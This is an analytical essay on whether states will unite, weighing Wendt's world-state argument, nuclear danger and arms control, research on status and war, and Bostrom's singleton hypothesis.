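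The record since 1945 is mixed. Lebow (2025), in his *Introduction* to *Why Nations Still Fight*, notes that wars between states have become less frequent over four centuries and that western Europe, long the main battleground of the great powers, has been at peace for eighty years. But he also counts 88 significant uses of force between states since 1945, most often started by the United States, followed by Russia. *Is War in Decline* (2025) describes the changes in warfare so far as "somewhat superficial" and finds that existing theories cannot show whether they will deepen into a true decline.

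Lee, in *Freedom, the State, and War*, instead uses Hegel to argue that settling the struggle for recognition at home can make a state more confrontational abroad. Citizens whose state protects their rights and welfare come to see it as what makes their freedom possible, and their attachment to it shows in wartime. *A Hegelian realist constructivist account of war, identity, and state formation* adds that Hegel saw treaties as a form of recognition between states but did not think they ruled out war, which he believed helped to hold a nation together. Wendt answers that citizens will not accept the losses modern war brings. That may be true, but it makes this step of his argument depend at least as much on weapons as on recognition.

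A world society comes about when states also recognise each other's citizens and settle all their disputes peacefully. They have not yet promised to help each other, so if a revolution brought to power a government that rejected the rules, the states it attacked could not count on anyone's support.

Wendt uses an example with three states to explain why mutual defence should follow. A and B are at peace, so they need fewer weapons, and each recognises the other's people. C then threatens B but not A. If C conquers B, A will face a hostile army on a border that used to be safe, so A has an interest in defending B. Since B has the same interest in defending A, the two form a permanent alliance. Wendt adds that states which make such alliances are more likely to survive, so the practice should spread.

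Suppose guarding a hostile border would cost state A 10 units a year, and helping state B would cost 30 units once. If A's help saves B, A recovers the cost in three years. But if any one of three neighbours could save B, each has a reason to leave the fighting to the others. A state on a different continent has no border with B, so it has even less reason to help. Neighbours can also misjudge the danger, as Qi did in ancient China. Wendt relies on a shared identity to overcome such problems, and Greenhill disputes this step in his argument.

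If every state joined an alliance of this kind, the world would have collective security, in which all members defend any member that is attacked. Governments would then recognise a duty to help each other as well as a duty not to attack. Wendt sees regional examples in NATO, which outlived the Cold War, and in the cooperation of the European great powers after Napoleon's defeat.

### From promises to enforcement

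Wendt considers collective security unstable, although many liberal theorists would stop there because it seems to give everyone both recognition and protection. Its members remain sovereign, so one could leave and rearm, and the others would have no right to stop it. A member's later government could also break its predecessor's promise, withdraw recognition from a people and start killing them.

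Wendt concludes that recognition which nobody can enforce is "in the end not really recognition at all". A tenant whose landlord may evict her at any time is not secure, however kind he is, because she depends on his goodwill rather than on a legal right to stay. Wendt thinks people and states will keep struggling until they have recognition as a right, and that only a world state can enforce such a right against every other state. His case for going beyond collective security rests mainly on this claim.

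Wendt gives two further reasons why states would move toward a world state and not fall back. Memories of earlier wars would make a return to anarchy unattractive. And states that already defend each other would find it hard to justify refusing a law that required them to do so, because in his view the only reason to refuse would be to keep the option of changing their minds. But a government that fully intends to respect foreigners could also refuse because it distrusts the institution that would enforce the law. Its rivals might control that institution, or the institution might make bad decisions.

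Members of a world state would still depend partly on its goodwill, since no higher power could make it respect their rights. Wendt raises a similar difficulty against Hobbes. If people are safe from each other only under a superior force, then the soldiers and police who make up that force need a superior of their own, and so on without end. In existing states, courts, elections and a division of powers make abuse less likely but cannot rule it out.

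If such safeguards are enough for genuine recognition, a sufficiently dependable alliance might be enough too. If recognition instead requires a guarantee, no state can provide one, including a world state. Wendt could reply that courts are much more dependable than promises between armed governments. That is plausible, but it makes the difference between collective security and a world state one of degree, and states might accept less safety to keep their independence.

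Wendt also believes that recognition is worth having only if people give it freely. Enforcement is compatible with this if states bind themselves voluntarily, as people do when they sign a contract. But a region that joined willingly may want to leave fifty years later, and Wendt's world state would have the power to stop it. He grants that force could then provide only temporary security, not recognition.

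### Why great powers would give up their privileges

Wendt expects individuals and small states, which have little to lose from enforceable law, to drive the process. Great powers are the main obstacle. They are less vulnerable, they can treat other states much as they like, and in his view their right to restrict immigration helps keep them rich.

Wendt thinks great powers cannot keep this position indefinitely. As destructive weapons spread, small states and armed groups that want recognition will be increasingly able to threaten them, and he names North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples. Small and medium-sized states may also federate into new great powers and start arms races with the old ones. Great powers will then have to choose between facing growing threats and accepting a law that binds everyone, and he expects rational ones to accept the law.

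So far, great powers have found other responses. After al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan and expanded its security services. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after Wendt's article appeared, and the United States has responded with sanctions, missile defences and, in 2018 and 2019, summit meetings. None of these responses involved accepting a common authority. Twenty-three years is a short time on Wendt's scale, and he predicted that great powers would learn slowly. Still, in both of his examples the United States has spent heavily to keep its freedom of action.

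Enforceable recognition would also end these threats only if the lack of it had caused them. Al-Qaeda wanted to overthrow governments that it considered un-Islamic, so a world state that protected those governments would have been another enemy. A world state that recognised every individual would have to protect North Koreans from their government, which would not welcome this. If small states federated into new great powers, each would acquire the same reasons to keep its sovereignty that the existing great powers have.

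Governments can use the idea of recognition to resist a higher authority. In 2016 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration on international law that upheld the sovereign equality of states and opposed intervention in their internal affairs. They were asking for a kind of recognition that a world state would take away. Wendt would regard such resistance as only delaying a world state, but it may reflect a lasting disagreement over whether recognition means protection under a shared law or freedom from interference.

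### Whether a world state would last

Kant feared that a world state would be despotic. Wendt replies that a despotic world state would be unstable, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition, and that a stable one would have to recognise all its members as equals. He admits that a world government would be remote from its people, as each would be one voice among billions. Large democracies already have this problem, and they reduce it through representation and local self-government. People also judge governments by their economic results and by whether they protect everyone's equal standing. Wendt adds that the present system is despotic in its own way, since states can kill foreigners without having to answer to them.

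This is a reasonable argument that a world state could be less arbitrary than anarchy. Wendt's claim that a despotic world state would fall is weaker, because it relies on the generalization that unequal orders eventually fail. A world despot would also have an advantage earlier despots lacked, since no foreign state could arm rebels or shelter exiles.

Wendt counts nationalism as evidence for his argument, even though it multiplied the number of states in the twentieth century. He writes that in 1945 a majority of the world's people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects. The United Nations estimates that nearly a third lived in colonies. They struggled for independence because they wanted recognition, and Wendt argues that only peoples who have it can join a larger union freely and remain in it willingly.

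Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania fit this account well. They regained their independence from the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union in 2004. But they also joined NATO in 2004, largely out of fear of Russia, and fear of an outside power could not hold a worldwide union together. Most former colonies have guarded their sovereignty more closely. Their independence may be a necessary step towards a voluntary world state, as Wendt argues, but it is not evidence that they will go on to join one.

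The remaining objection is that if every self needs another to recognise it, a world state that includes all of humanity seems to lack one. Wendt answers that the world state and its members could recognise each other, as governments and citizens do now. Existing states also define themselves by contrast with foreigners, and he suggests that a world state could contrast itself with the past instead. Its people would see themselves as having left anarchy behind, much as Germany defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state.

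Wendt admits that the past cannot literally recognise anyone. Germany is an imperfect parallel because it has neighbours, whose acceptance its governments worked hard to regain after 1945. No state has ever existed without foreigners. Memories of anarchy might hold a world state together for a generation or two, but they would probably matter less once nobody alive remembered a war.

### Whether states already have equal standing

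The United Nations Charter of 1945 declares all member states equal in sovereignty. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India. If thin recognition means standing as an independent subject under the law, nearly all states already have it without a world state.

Wendt would reply that this recognition is incomplete, because no one can enforce it against a great power and because individuals have no secure standing outside their own state. Both points are correct, but individuals have gained some standing without a common government. Anyone, including a foreigner, can take a member state of the Council of Europe to the European Court of Human Rights for violating their rights. The court has no police, and governments sometimes ignore its judgments, but it shows that recognition can extend across borders while states remain sovereign.

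Wendt's theory implies that people will keep struggling until they have recognition they can enforce worldwide. The most visible struggles today have other aims. Kosovo and Palestine seek full membership in the existing society of states, and many secessionists want to join it. If they succeed, they will have the sovereignty that Wendt expects states to give up later. Rising powers, which already have equal standing, want a higher rank.

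### Rank and war

Historical research supports Wendt's claim that states fight for more than security. Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) examines the motives behind wars involving great and rising powers since 1648. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, Lebow attributes only 19 of 94 wars to the search for security. He found that standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62, and that revenge played a part in another 11. But by standing he means a state's rank, which is a matter of thick recognition, not the equal status that a law can provide.

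Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, tested the connection statistically. He measured each state's status by its position in the network of diplomatic relations and compared it with the status its material strength would lead it to expect. A state that ranks fifth in its group by strength but tenth by diplomatic standing has a status deficit. States with status deficits were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Deficits within a state's own community, such as its region, mattered most. Renshon found that starting a conflict, and winning one, raised a state's status over the following five and ten years.

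Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, attributes the apparent reward for fighting to a statistical error. A state's strength may affect both how often it fights and how its diplomatic rank changes, so researchers have to control for it. They had assumed a linear relationship between strength and changes in rank, but the relationship is curved. After Ward corrected for this, starting a dispute no longer appeared to raise a state's status, and winning one appeared to raise it less. The correction does not affect the finding that states with status deficits start more wars, but it suggests that war is a poor way to remove a deficit. This would support Wendt's argument if leaders noticed it.

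Other researchers question how well these studies isolate status. In the roundtable on Renshon's book, Robert Trager points out that a dissatisfied state is by definition stronger than its status suggests, which alone might explain why such states attack relatively weaker opponents. Levy warns that leaders' statements are ambiguous. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, said that Russia would become a second-rank power if it failed to protect Serbia. Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia was concerned about status, but Levy thinks Russian leaders feared that concessions would make them look weak and shift the balance of power against them.

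In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Choi sees no clear consensus on status and war. Choi argues that researchers have focused too much on the mismatch between a state's strength and the recognition it receives, and that a state may also fight because its standing is falling. In nearly 200 years of military disputes, states that were losing their place in several diplomatic communities were significantly more likely to start a conflict. Renshon's and Choi's results suggest that standing matters to states, but neither shows that equal legal status would satisfy them.

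A world state could make all states equal before the law, but they could not all be great powers, because one state can move up a ranking only if another moves down. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned for permanent seats on the UN Security Council for two decades, but a permanent seat would no longer be a mark of distinction if every state had one. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* treats status as a claim to rights that only some states have. It examines why the United States refused to accept Japan as an equal in the decades before the Second World War, when Japan was seeking equality with the leading powers rather than with all states.

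Established powers can reduce the danger by admitting newcomers to their ranks. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four recent books, reports Michelle Murray's argument that conflict escalates when the balance of power changes mainly because established powers refuse to recognise rising ones. If she is right, timely recognition could prevent some wars. But it would enlarge a privileged group and leave the states outside it unequal.

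Wendt expects rivalry for esteem to continue but become peaceful. Such rivalry sometimes becomes peaceful without a world state. Levy and others link Germany's costly naval race with Britain to its desire for status, yet Germany abandoned the race in 1911 and 1912 because it could not win. Lebow believes that many governments have since learned to seek standing peacefully, but that the great powers on the whole have not. Competition for rank gives the great powers no reason to form a world state if they can learn this while remaining sovereign, and it will make forming one harder if they can learn it only under a world state.

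## Danger as a reason for states to unite

States might unite for safety even if they did not care about recognition. The argument is that weapons become more destructive until a state of a given size can no longer protect its people, who then organise their protection on a larger scale. Cannon could break castle walls, so lords who had relied on walls lost their independence to kings. Nuclear missiles can reach every country, so by the same reasoning an organisation that could protect people from them would have to cover the whole world.

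### From castle walls to nuclear missiles

The political scientist John Herz gave an early version of the argument in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). For centuries, rulers had been sovereign over the land their armies could defend. Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) explains that Herz described this territory as having a hard shell. Blockades and bombers had already cracked the shell, and nuclear weapons bypassed it. Herz concluded that the state's role as the basic unit of protection had become doubtful.

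In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz called his earlier thesis somewhat rash and saw signs that territorial states were recovering. Intercontinental missiles, for example, had made the superpowers' bases in other countries less important. If states did fail, he now expected "genuine, raw chaos" rather than a higher authority.

Daniel Deudney turned the idea into a general theory of how weapons affect the size of states. According to Craig's summary in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, states have repeatedly grown to keep up with the reach of weapons. The Second World War overwhelmed states of ordinary European size and left two continental-sized states dominant, but even those are too small to survive a nuclear war.

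Wendt points out that better weapons can enlarge states in two ways. If rivals are equally armed, war between them becomes more damaging, so they gain more by pooling their security. If one side has better weapons, it can conquer the others, as European states with gunpowder did overseas. Kings with cannon also expanded their states by conquest. Much of the growth of states is therefore weak evidence that equally armed states will merge to escape a common danger.

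Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, adds dangers that nobody understood in 1945. In the 1970s scientists found that a nuclear war could strip away much of the ozone layer. In the 1980s they calculated that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the continents for years. An attacker might therefore ruin its own harvests even if its victim never fired back. Deudney claims only that union has become useful for survival and more probable, not that it is inevitable. According to Wendt, Deudney stops there because he thinks the main cause, new technology, comes from outside the system of states.

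### Rivalry as the source of the weapons

Wendt argues that anarchy itself produces the weapons, which would make the pressure to unite permanent. A state that cannot be sure of its neighbours' intentions arms itself, they arm in response, and it feels less safe. Each state also looks for better weapons, because a technical lead may win a war, and any state that falls behind must catch up or risk defeat. War therefore grows more destructive as long as states remain rivals.

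The atomic bomb fits this account. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) recalled that the United States had built it to prevent Germany from using one. The Soviet Union then built its own, first tested in 1949.

But rivals want weapons that win wars or prevent them, and these are not always the most destructive ones. The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked around 1960, and the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever in 1961. Both countries later built smaller warheads, because accurate missiles did not need such large ones. They also put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find and destroy in a surprise attack. Each side could then be more confident that it could retaliate, which made anarchy easier to live with, so an arms race can relieve some of the pressure to unite that it creates.

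### Kavka's two objections

Wendt doubts that fear alone will unite states, based on two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Hobbes argued that individuals need a government because even a weak person can kill a strong one. Nuclear weapons make states vulnerable in a similar way, but an attacker cannot expect to survive the victim's retaliation. States whose leaders are not suicidal may therefore prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty, as the superpowers did in the Cold War.

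Kavka also argued that a common power can be in everyone's interest while nobody has good reason to submit first. Suppose each of two states gains 3 if both disarm under a common authority, and 2 if it keeps its weapons. A state that disarms while the other secretly keeps its bombs loses 200. If *q* is the probability that the other state really disarms, disarming is the better choice only if

3*q* − 200(1 − *q*) > 2

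This requires *q* to be above 0.995. If the loss were only 2, *q* would only have to be above 0.8. More destructive weapons give states more to gain from a common authority, but they also make it more dangerous to rely on one that might fail.

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned much like this in 1946, when the United States was considering whether to hand its atomic weapons to an international agency. Craig reports that they thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough.

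### The attempt to hand over the bomb

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international agency would control atomic energy and inspect every country. The Security Council could punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would hand over nothing until the inspections were complete, so Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his own atomic project while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote, and the plan was never carried out.

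Craig concludes that neither government would disarm without an authority strong enough to guarantee that the other had disarmed too, and that neither would accept such an authority if the other controlled it. He raises the same objection to Deudney's proposal that states restrain each other through powerful arms control institutions instead of a central government. Craig thinks only the United States could lead these institutions, and that Russia and China would therefore reject them. His own preferred solution, a world state that holds all nuclear weapons, faces much the same problem, because somebody would have to run it and, as Craig recognises, states would refuse a world government dominated by one of them.

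### The League of Nations and the United Nations

Wendt cites the attempts to create collective security after 1815, 1918 and 1945 as evidence that destructive wars give states an incentive to unite. The attempts became more ambitious. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers met at occasional congresses. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, was a permanent organisation whose members promised to protect each other against aggression. But its council usually had to agree unanimously, could only recommend military action and had no troops. The United States never joined, and Germany, Japan and Italy left in the 1930s.

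The UN's founders gave the Security Council the power to make decisions that bind every member. They also expected members to make special agreements to provide it with armed forces, but no government ever has. UN peacekeepers are soldiers and police on loan from governments, which can take them back. Neither the UN nor the League of Nations gained armed forces of its own, even though the wars that preceded them killed tens of millions of people.

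Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, almost three weeks before the first atomic test, so the UN was not a response to nuclear weapons. If greater danger produces closer union, the bomb should have led to something stronger than the UN. The Baruch Plan might have been a first step towards that, but it failed within a year.

### World government or destruction

Many people in the 1940s believed that humanity had only two options. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, wrote within days of the attack on Hiroshima that either "war or civilization must end". He thought that ending war would require an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quoted Einstein's 1945 view that "war is inevitable" as long as powerful sovereign nations exist. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*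 reports that he joined a senator, a Supreme Court justice and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World".

By 1947 Einstein was writing that world government "is certain to come in time", though perhaps only after another world war. That December, The Spectator (1947) described a lecture by Russell on how humanity could avoid extinction. He argued that international inspection might stop countries from making atomic weapons in peacetime, but that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them in wartime.

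More than eighty years after Hiroshima, there has been neither a world government nor a nuclear war. Russell correctly predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would refuse to pool their weapons, but the world war he expected to follow has not yet happened. Einstein gave no date, so nothing has refuted his forecast. But Deudney notes that in the first years after 1945, people widely expected a nuclear war soon unless the world reorganised itself politically, and that expectation has clearly failed.

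### What survival can show

A defender of the forecast could reply that humanity has been lucky. Deudney points to records released in recent decades showing that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear war than people had thought. Accidents with nuclear weapons and their control systems have added to the danger.

If *p* is the yearly chance of a war that ends civilisation, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)^81.

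| Chance of such a war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

Survival since 1945 is good evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but it barely helps to decide between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Yet the chance of surviving another two centuries is about 13 per cent at an annual risk of 1 per cent, and about 82 per cent at 0.1 per cent.

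Survivorship makes the evidence weaker still. If a nuclear war would leave nobody to study the question, everyone who studies it will find a record without such a war, however high the risk was. The record is still some evidence of low risk. Someone who has pointed a revolver at her own head and pulled the trigger twenty times has good reason to think it is unloaded, even though she would not have survived if it were loaded. Survivorship also doesn't explain why there has been no smaller nuclear war since 1945, because such a war would have left plenty of witnesses. Near misses leave witnesses too, and they suggest a higher risk than the peaceful record alone does.

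Survivorship bias can't explain why the forecast that humanity had only a few decades to choose between world government and destruction failed. If the forecast had been right, anyone still alive today would be living under a world government.

A forecast without a deadline can still be right, since deterrence may fail one day. But the danger that encourages states to unite could also prevent a world state, by ending civilisation first. Suppose that each year the chance of a world state forming is 0.5 per cent and the chance of a war that ends civilisation is 1 per cent. The probability that the world state comes first is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third. Danger would make a world state inevitable only if states were certain to unite before such a war, and neither Herz nor Deudney gives a reason to think they are.

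### Arms control up to 2026

Governments responded to the danger mostly by limiting weapons they kept under their own control. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their arsenals. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Nedal notes in *Risks from great power competition* that experts in the 1950s and 1960s expected 20 or 30 nuclear powers, but there are nine. He attributes this partly to American dominance and partly to cooperation between the superpowers.

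This cooperation reduced the danger without a common government, which is evidence against the claim that states had to choose between world government and destruction. It has also proved easy to reverse. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. By then China, which no such treaty had ever covered, had roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020.

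A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Deudney blames governments for not keeping up arms control and rejects the view that arms control itself has failed. Even if he is right, the arms control treaties lapsed while relations between Russia and the United States were at their worst in decades, and rising danger did not bring the two governments closer together.

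Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, suggests that how states see themselves hinders common security, but that governments could change this. That would support Wendt's view that states need a shared identity as well as a shared danger.

### Catastrophe as a trigger

The League and the UN fit Bostrom's suggestion that a catastrophe could build support for a singleton, but past shocks also produced new divisions.

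| Shock | New cooperation | New division |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | League of Nations | break-up of the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires |
| Second World War | United Nations, first European institutions | two armed blocs, break-up of colonial empires |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | direct link between Washington and Moscow, partial test ban | France and China stayed outside the ban |
| Covid-19 | agreement on pandemics | United States left the World Health Organization |

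None of these shocks led governments to place their armies under a worldwide authority. Western Europe came closest, though only on a regional scale. In 1951 six countries that had recently been at war agreed to pool their coal and steel industries. The following year they signed a treaty to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954.

A worse catastrophe would not necessarily bring the world closer to union. Russell expected that if both sides in a war used atomic bombs, all large cities and centres of government would be destroyed, leaving small farming communities that governed themselves. This would greatly increase the number of polities and undo much of the trend Carneiro described. A catastrophe could help create a world state only if it frightened governments into giving up control of their armed forces and still left them able to build a common authority.

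A war could also leave one power strong enough to rule the rest. Russell hoped for this, because he did not expect states to unite voluntarily. Einstein thought that a world government founded on military victory could last only through "the permanent militarization of the human race". The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Russell believed it could have forced almost every other country to disarm with one or two short wars, but he correctly predicted that it would not try.

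## Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Conquest, the search for recognition and fear of nuclear war could each unite the world only by bringing its governments under one authority. Bostrom's hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, could come true in other ways. Bostrom defends it in a few paragraphs at the end of a short paper, and his reasons amount to six premises:

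1. Human societies have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies.
2. If this trend continues, it will end in a singleton.
3. New technologies will affect how easily one can form. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI could help. Cryptography could hinder singletons that rely on strong central control.
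4. One agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), and then stop everyone else from catching up.
5. If only a singleton can solve certain global problems, and these become more prominent, support for one could grow.
6. Once formed, a singleton might last for ever, because it could use surveillance and similar technologies to suppress challenges from within.

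The first two premises extrapolate from the past, while the fourth and fifth describe ways a singleton could form even if the trend stopped. Bostrom doesn't say how much weight he gives each. Suppose the trend has a 20 per cent chance of producing a singleton, a decisive lead 30 per cent, and the demand for coordination 20 per cent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 55 per cent, even though each is unlikely on its own. But they are probably not independent, because governments determined to keep their sovereignty would resist all three. If the two less likely routes worked only when the most likely one did, the combined chance would be 30 per cent.

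The fifth premise can also count against the hypothesis. Bostrom notes that if a singleton's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" could make one less likely.

### How broad the concept is

Several of Bostrom's examples of a singleton are nothing like a government. One is a human mind that someone copies into a computer and improves until it dominates the world. Another is a world in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same basic values. Bostrom counts the values and their holders together as a single agency.

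A moral code could also become a singleton if it told its followers to favour each other. Suppose each follower gives up 3 units a year to follow the code, and receives favours worth 10 units a year when everyone follows it. If a fraction *x* of the population follows the code, a follower receives 10*x*, so joining is worthwhile once *x* exceeds 0.3. Beyond that point even selfish people join, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom adds that people must be able to detect and punish violations, and that the code must be detailed enough to direct world society towards common goals, which a universal rule against murder would not be.

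However, shared values may not produce a single agency. Two generals who both believe the ablest commander should rule may still fight over which of them is abler. People with the same goals can also disagree about how to reach them. They need some way to settle such disputes, and anything that could do this for the whole world would look much more like a court or a government than like a set of values.

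Later writers have broadened the term further. An Effective Altruism Forum entry created by Pablo requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, which makes being a singleton a matter of degree. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter suggested that a singleton might be able to hold back harmful evolutionary pressures and do nothing else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he wasn't sure what such a limited singleton would mean. Bostrom's definition seems to exclude it, since a singleton must be able to control taxation and territory.

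A singleton cannot have an independent rival within reach, such as a colony on Mars. If colonies spread so far apart that they could no longer affect each other, each region might have its own singleton. Bostrom allows for several singletons in one universe, but he doesn't say whether his hypothesis would be true if several came from Earth.

Many outcomes would confirm the hypothesis, including a democratic republic, a dictatorship and a shared moral code. This makes it easier to satisfy than a forecast of a world state, but also less informative about the future.

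Bostrom uses one term because every singleton, whatever its form, could solve global coordination problems. This is a good reason to study the different forms together, but the first premise concerns human groups, so it still bears mainly on world government.

### The missing empires

Bostrom's list of levels leaves out empires. The Persian and Roman empires existed long before nation states and were larger than almost all of them. Many of today's states formed when empires broke up, so in much of the world the highest political unit became smaller when nation states arrived. The list roughly matches the order in which kinds of polity appeared, but authority did not move steadily to higher levels.

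Bostrom refers readers to Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) for evidence of the trend. Wright, a journalist, took his title from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, such as trade, both can gain or both can lose. Wright argued that inventions such as writing, money and the printing press let people play non-zero-sum games with more partners over greater distances. Societies that organised themselves to collect the gains prospered, and others copied them or lost out to them. War contributed too, because people who face a common enemy win or lose together.

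Wright expected this process to lead to global governance. He called this outcome destiny only in the sense that a poppy seed is destined to become a poppy, though many seeds never do.

His mechanism explains why people cooperate more widely, but cooperation often needs no common ruler. Two countries that agree on a railway gauge both gain, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. Twenty European states founded a telegraph union on this basis in 1865, and its successor still coordinates the world's telecommunications, though it cannot force its members to comply.

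Other games reward cheating. Suppose two countries share a dirty river, and each can spend 3 on a clean-up that is worth 2 to each country. If both spend, each gains 1. But if only one spends, it loses 1 and the other gains 2, so each does better by not spending, whatever the other does. An authority that could compel both to spend would leave both better off. But neighbours who deal with each other every year can often manage without one, since each can stop paying if the other does. Wright's argument therefore supports a singleton only if the world faces more and more problems that reward cheating and that separate powers cannot solve by themselves.

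### Problems that might require a singleton

Bostrom lists four problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. They are arms races, a race to colonise space that would waste its resources, extreme inequality if one group gained a decisive technological advantage, and evolution in a harmful direction. He took the colonisation race from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who later became one of his main critics.

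*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explains the last of these. If people could copy their minds into computers, the copies could copy themselves, and their number might double within days. Even if they colonised space at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of time, while their numbers could grow exponentially. Average income would fall towards subsistence. Minds that spent time on friendship or music would lose out to minds that only worked, and even consciousness might disappear if unconscious programs did the work more cheaply. Bostrom argues that if evolution is heading this way, only a singleton could prevent it, by changing which traits succeed.

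In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi studies the same danger and argues that a world government could in principle stop such competition, but so could strong cooperation between separate powers or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. A community that nobody could conquer could keep its concerts and its consciousness, even if they were inefficient. If Assadi is right, even this problem does not necessarily require a singleton.

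### Cells, bodies and ant colonies

Bostrom's paper on singletons begins the trend towards higher levels of organisation with hunter-gatherers, but others have extended it back to the origin of life. *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, describes increasingly high levels of organisation "in the history of life and humanity". Wright also devoted part of *Nonzero* to biology.

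The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described this history in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Free-living bacteria became parts of complex cells, single cells joined to form animals and plants, and some solitary insects came to live in colonies. After such a transition, units that once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A world state would similarly turn independent countries into parts of one political body.

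But each of these transitions produced many units of the new kind, such as bodies made of cells and colonies made of insects. In 2002 Tatiana Giraud and colleagues described a supercolony of Argentine ants that stretches for about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. Ants from opposite ends of it treat each other as nestmates, but they fight to the death with ants from a second supercolony in Catalonia.

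Natural selection needs many competing units. Cooperation among cells spread because bodies whose cells cooperated left more offspring than those whose cells did not. A body alone in the world would have had no rivals. The biological comparison therefore gives some reason to expect larger political units that compete with each other, but it provides no precedent for the last step, in which competition ends.

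In defense of the comparison, there are usually fewer units at each level than at the one below. A human body contains some 30 trillion human cells, whereas there are about eight billion human bodies. Enough further transitions on a finite planet would leave only one unit, but nothing guarantees that transitions will continue. Ants have lived in colonies for more than 100 million years without forming a higher level, and most bacteria have remained single cells for over three billion years. Unlike cells, people could also unite by choice, but the case for a singleton would then rest on their reasons for uniting, not on biology.

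In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom himself criticises the belief that evolution will keep moving in good directions because it has done so until now. He argues that past progress may have been luck, and that even if it was nearly inevitable, it might not continue. The past trend he describes includes growing "coordinated goal-directed organization", so his criticism also applies to the second premise.

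The record of life on Earth has the same survivorship problem as the record of nuclear peace. Bostrom imagines that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Observers on the remaining planets would still see an unbroken record of progress. This undermines the inference from the history of life more than that from the history of states, because people could also ask about the future in a world that had never grown beyond small kingdoms.

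### International bodies as a higher level

International bodies are the only recent step in Bostrom's trend, and they belong in it only if they hold authority over states. When a village became part of a chiefdom, its people had to obey the chief, but most international bodies can do little against a powerful member. In 2019 the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court by refusing to approve new judges. Multinational companies also depend on states to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

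The European Union is a partial exception. In 2021 its highest court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day for ignoring a ruling about its judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. This is real authority over a state, but Poland could have escaped it by leaving the union. Chase-Dunn and Inoue treat the growing importance of international organisations since the Napoleonic Wars as part of a long-term trend towards a global state, though they think the forces behind it are currently weak.

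In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes another kind of integration. Officials and experts from different countries increasingly belong to one community and hesitate to depart from its consensus on matters like finance, aviation, medicine and nuclear power. This is closer to Bostrom's singleton of shared values than to a world government, but it is still far from either, because governments that follow the same aviation rules continue to prepare for war with each other.

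International bodies are therefore mostly tools that states use together. They show that states can cooperate globally, but they do not yet form a higher level of authority over states the way kingdoms did over villages.

### Bostrom's later work

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied mainly on the fourth premise. He thought a machine was more likely to take minutes to years than decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change was fast and projects were not already working together, he expected the leading one to finish alone and form a singleton. He also discussed how a singleton could form later in a world shared by several powers, through another technological jump, a treaty, or the growth of groups of copied minds. Copies with identical goals would have little reason to cheat each other, so they could work together in larger organisations than people can.

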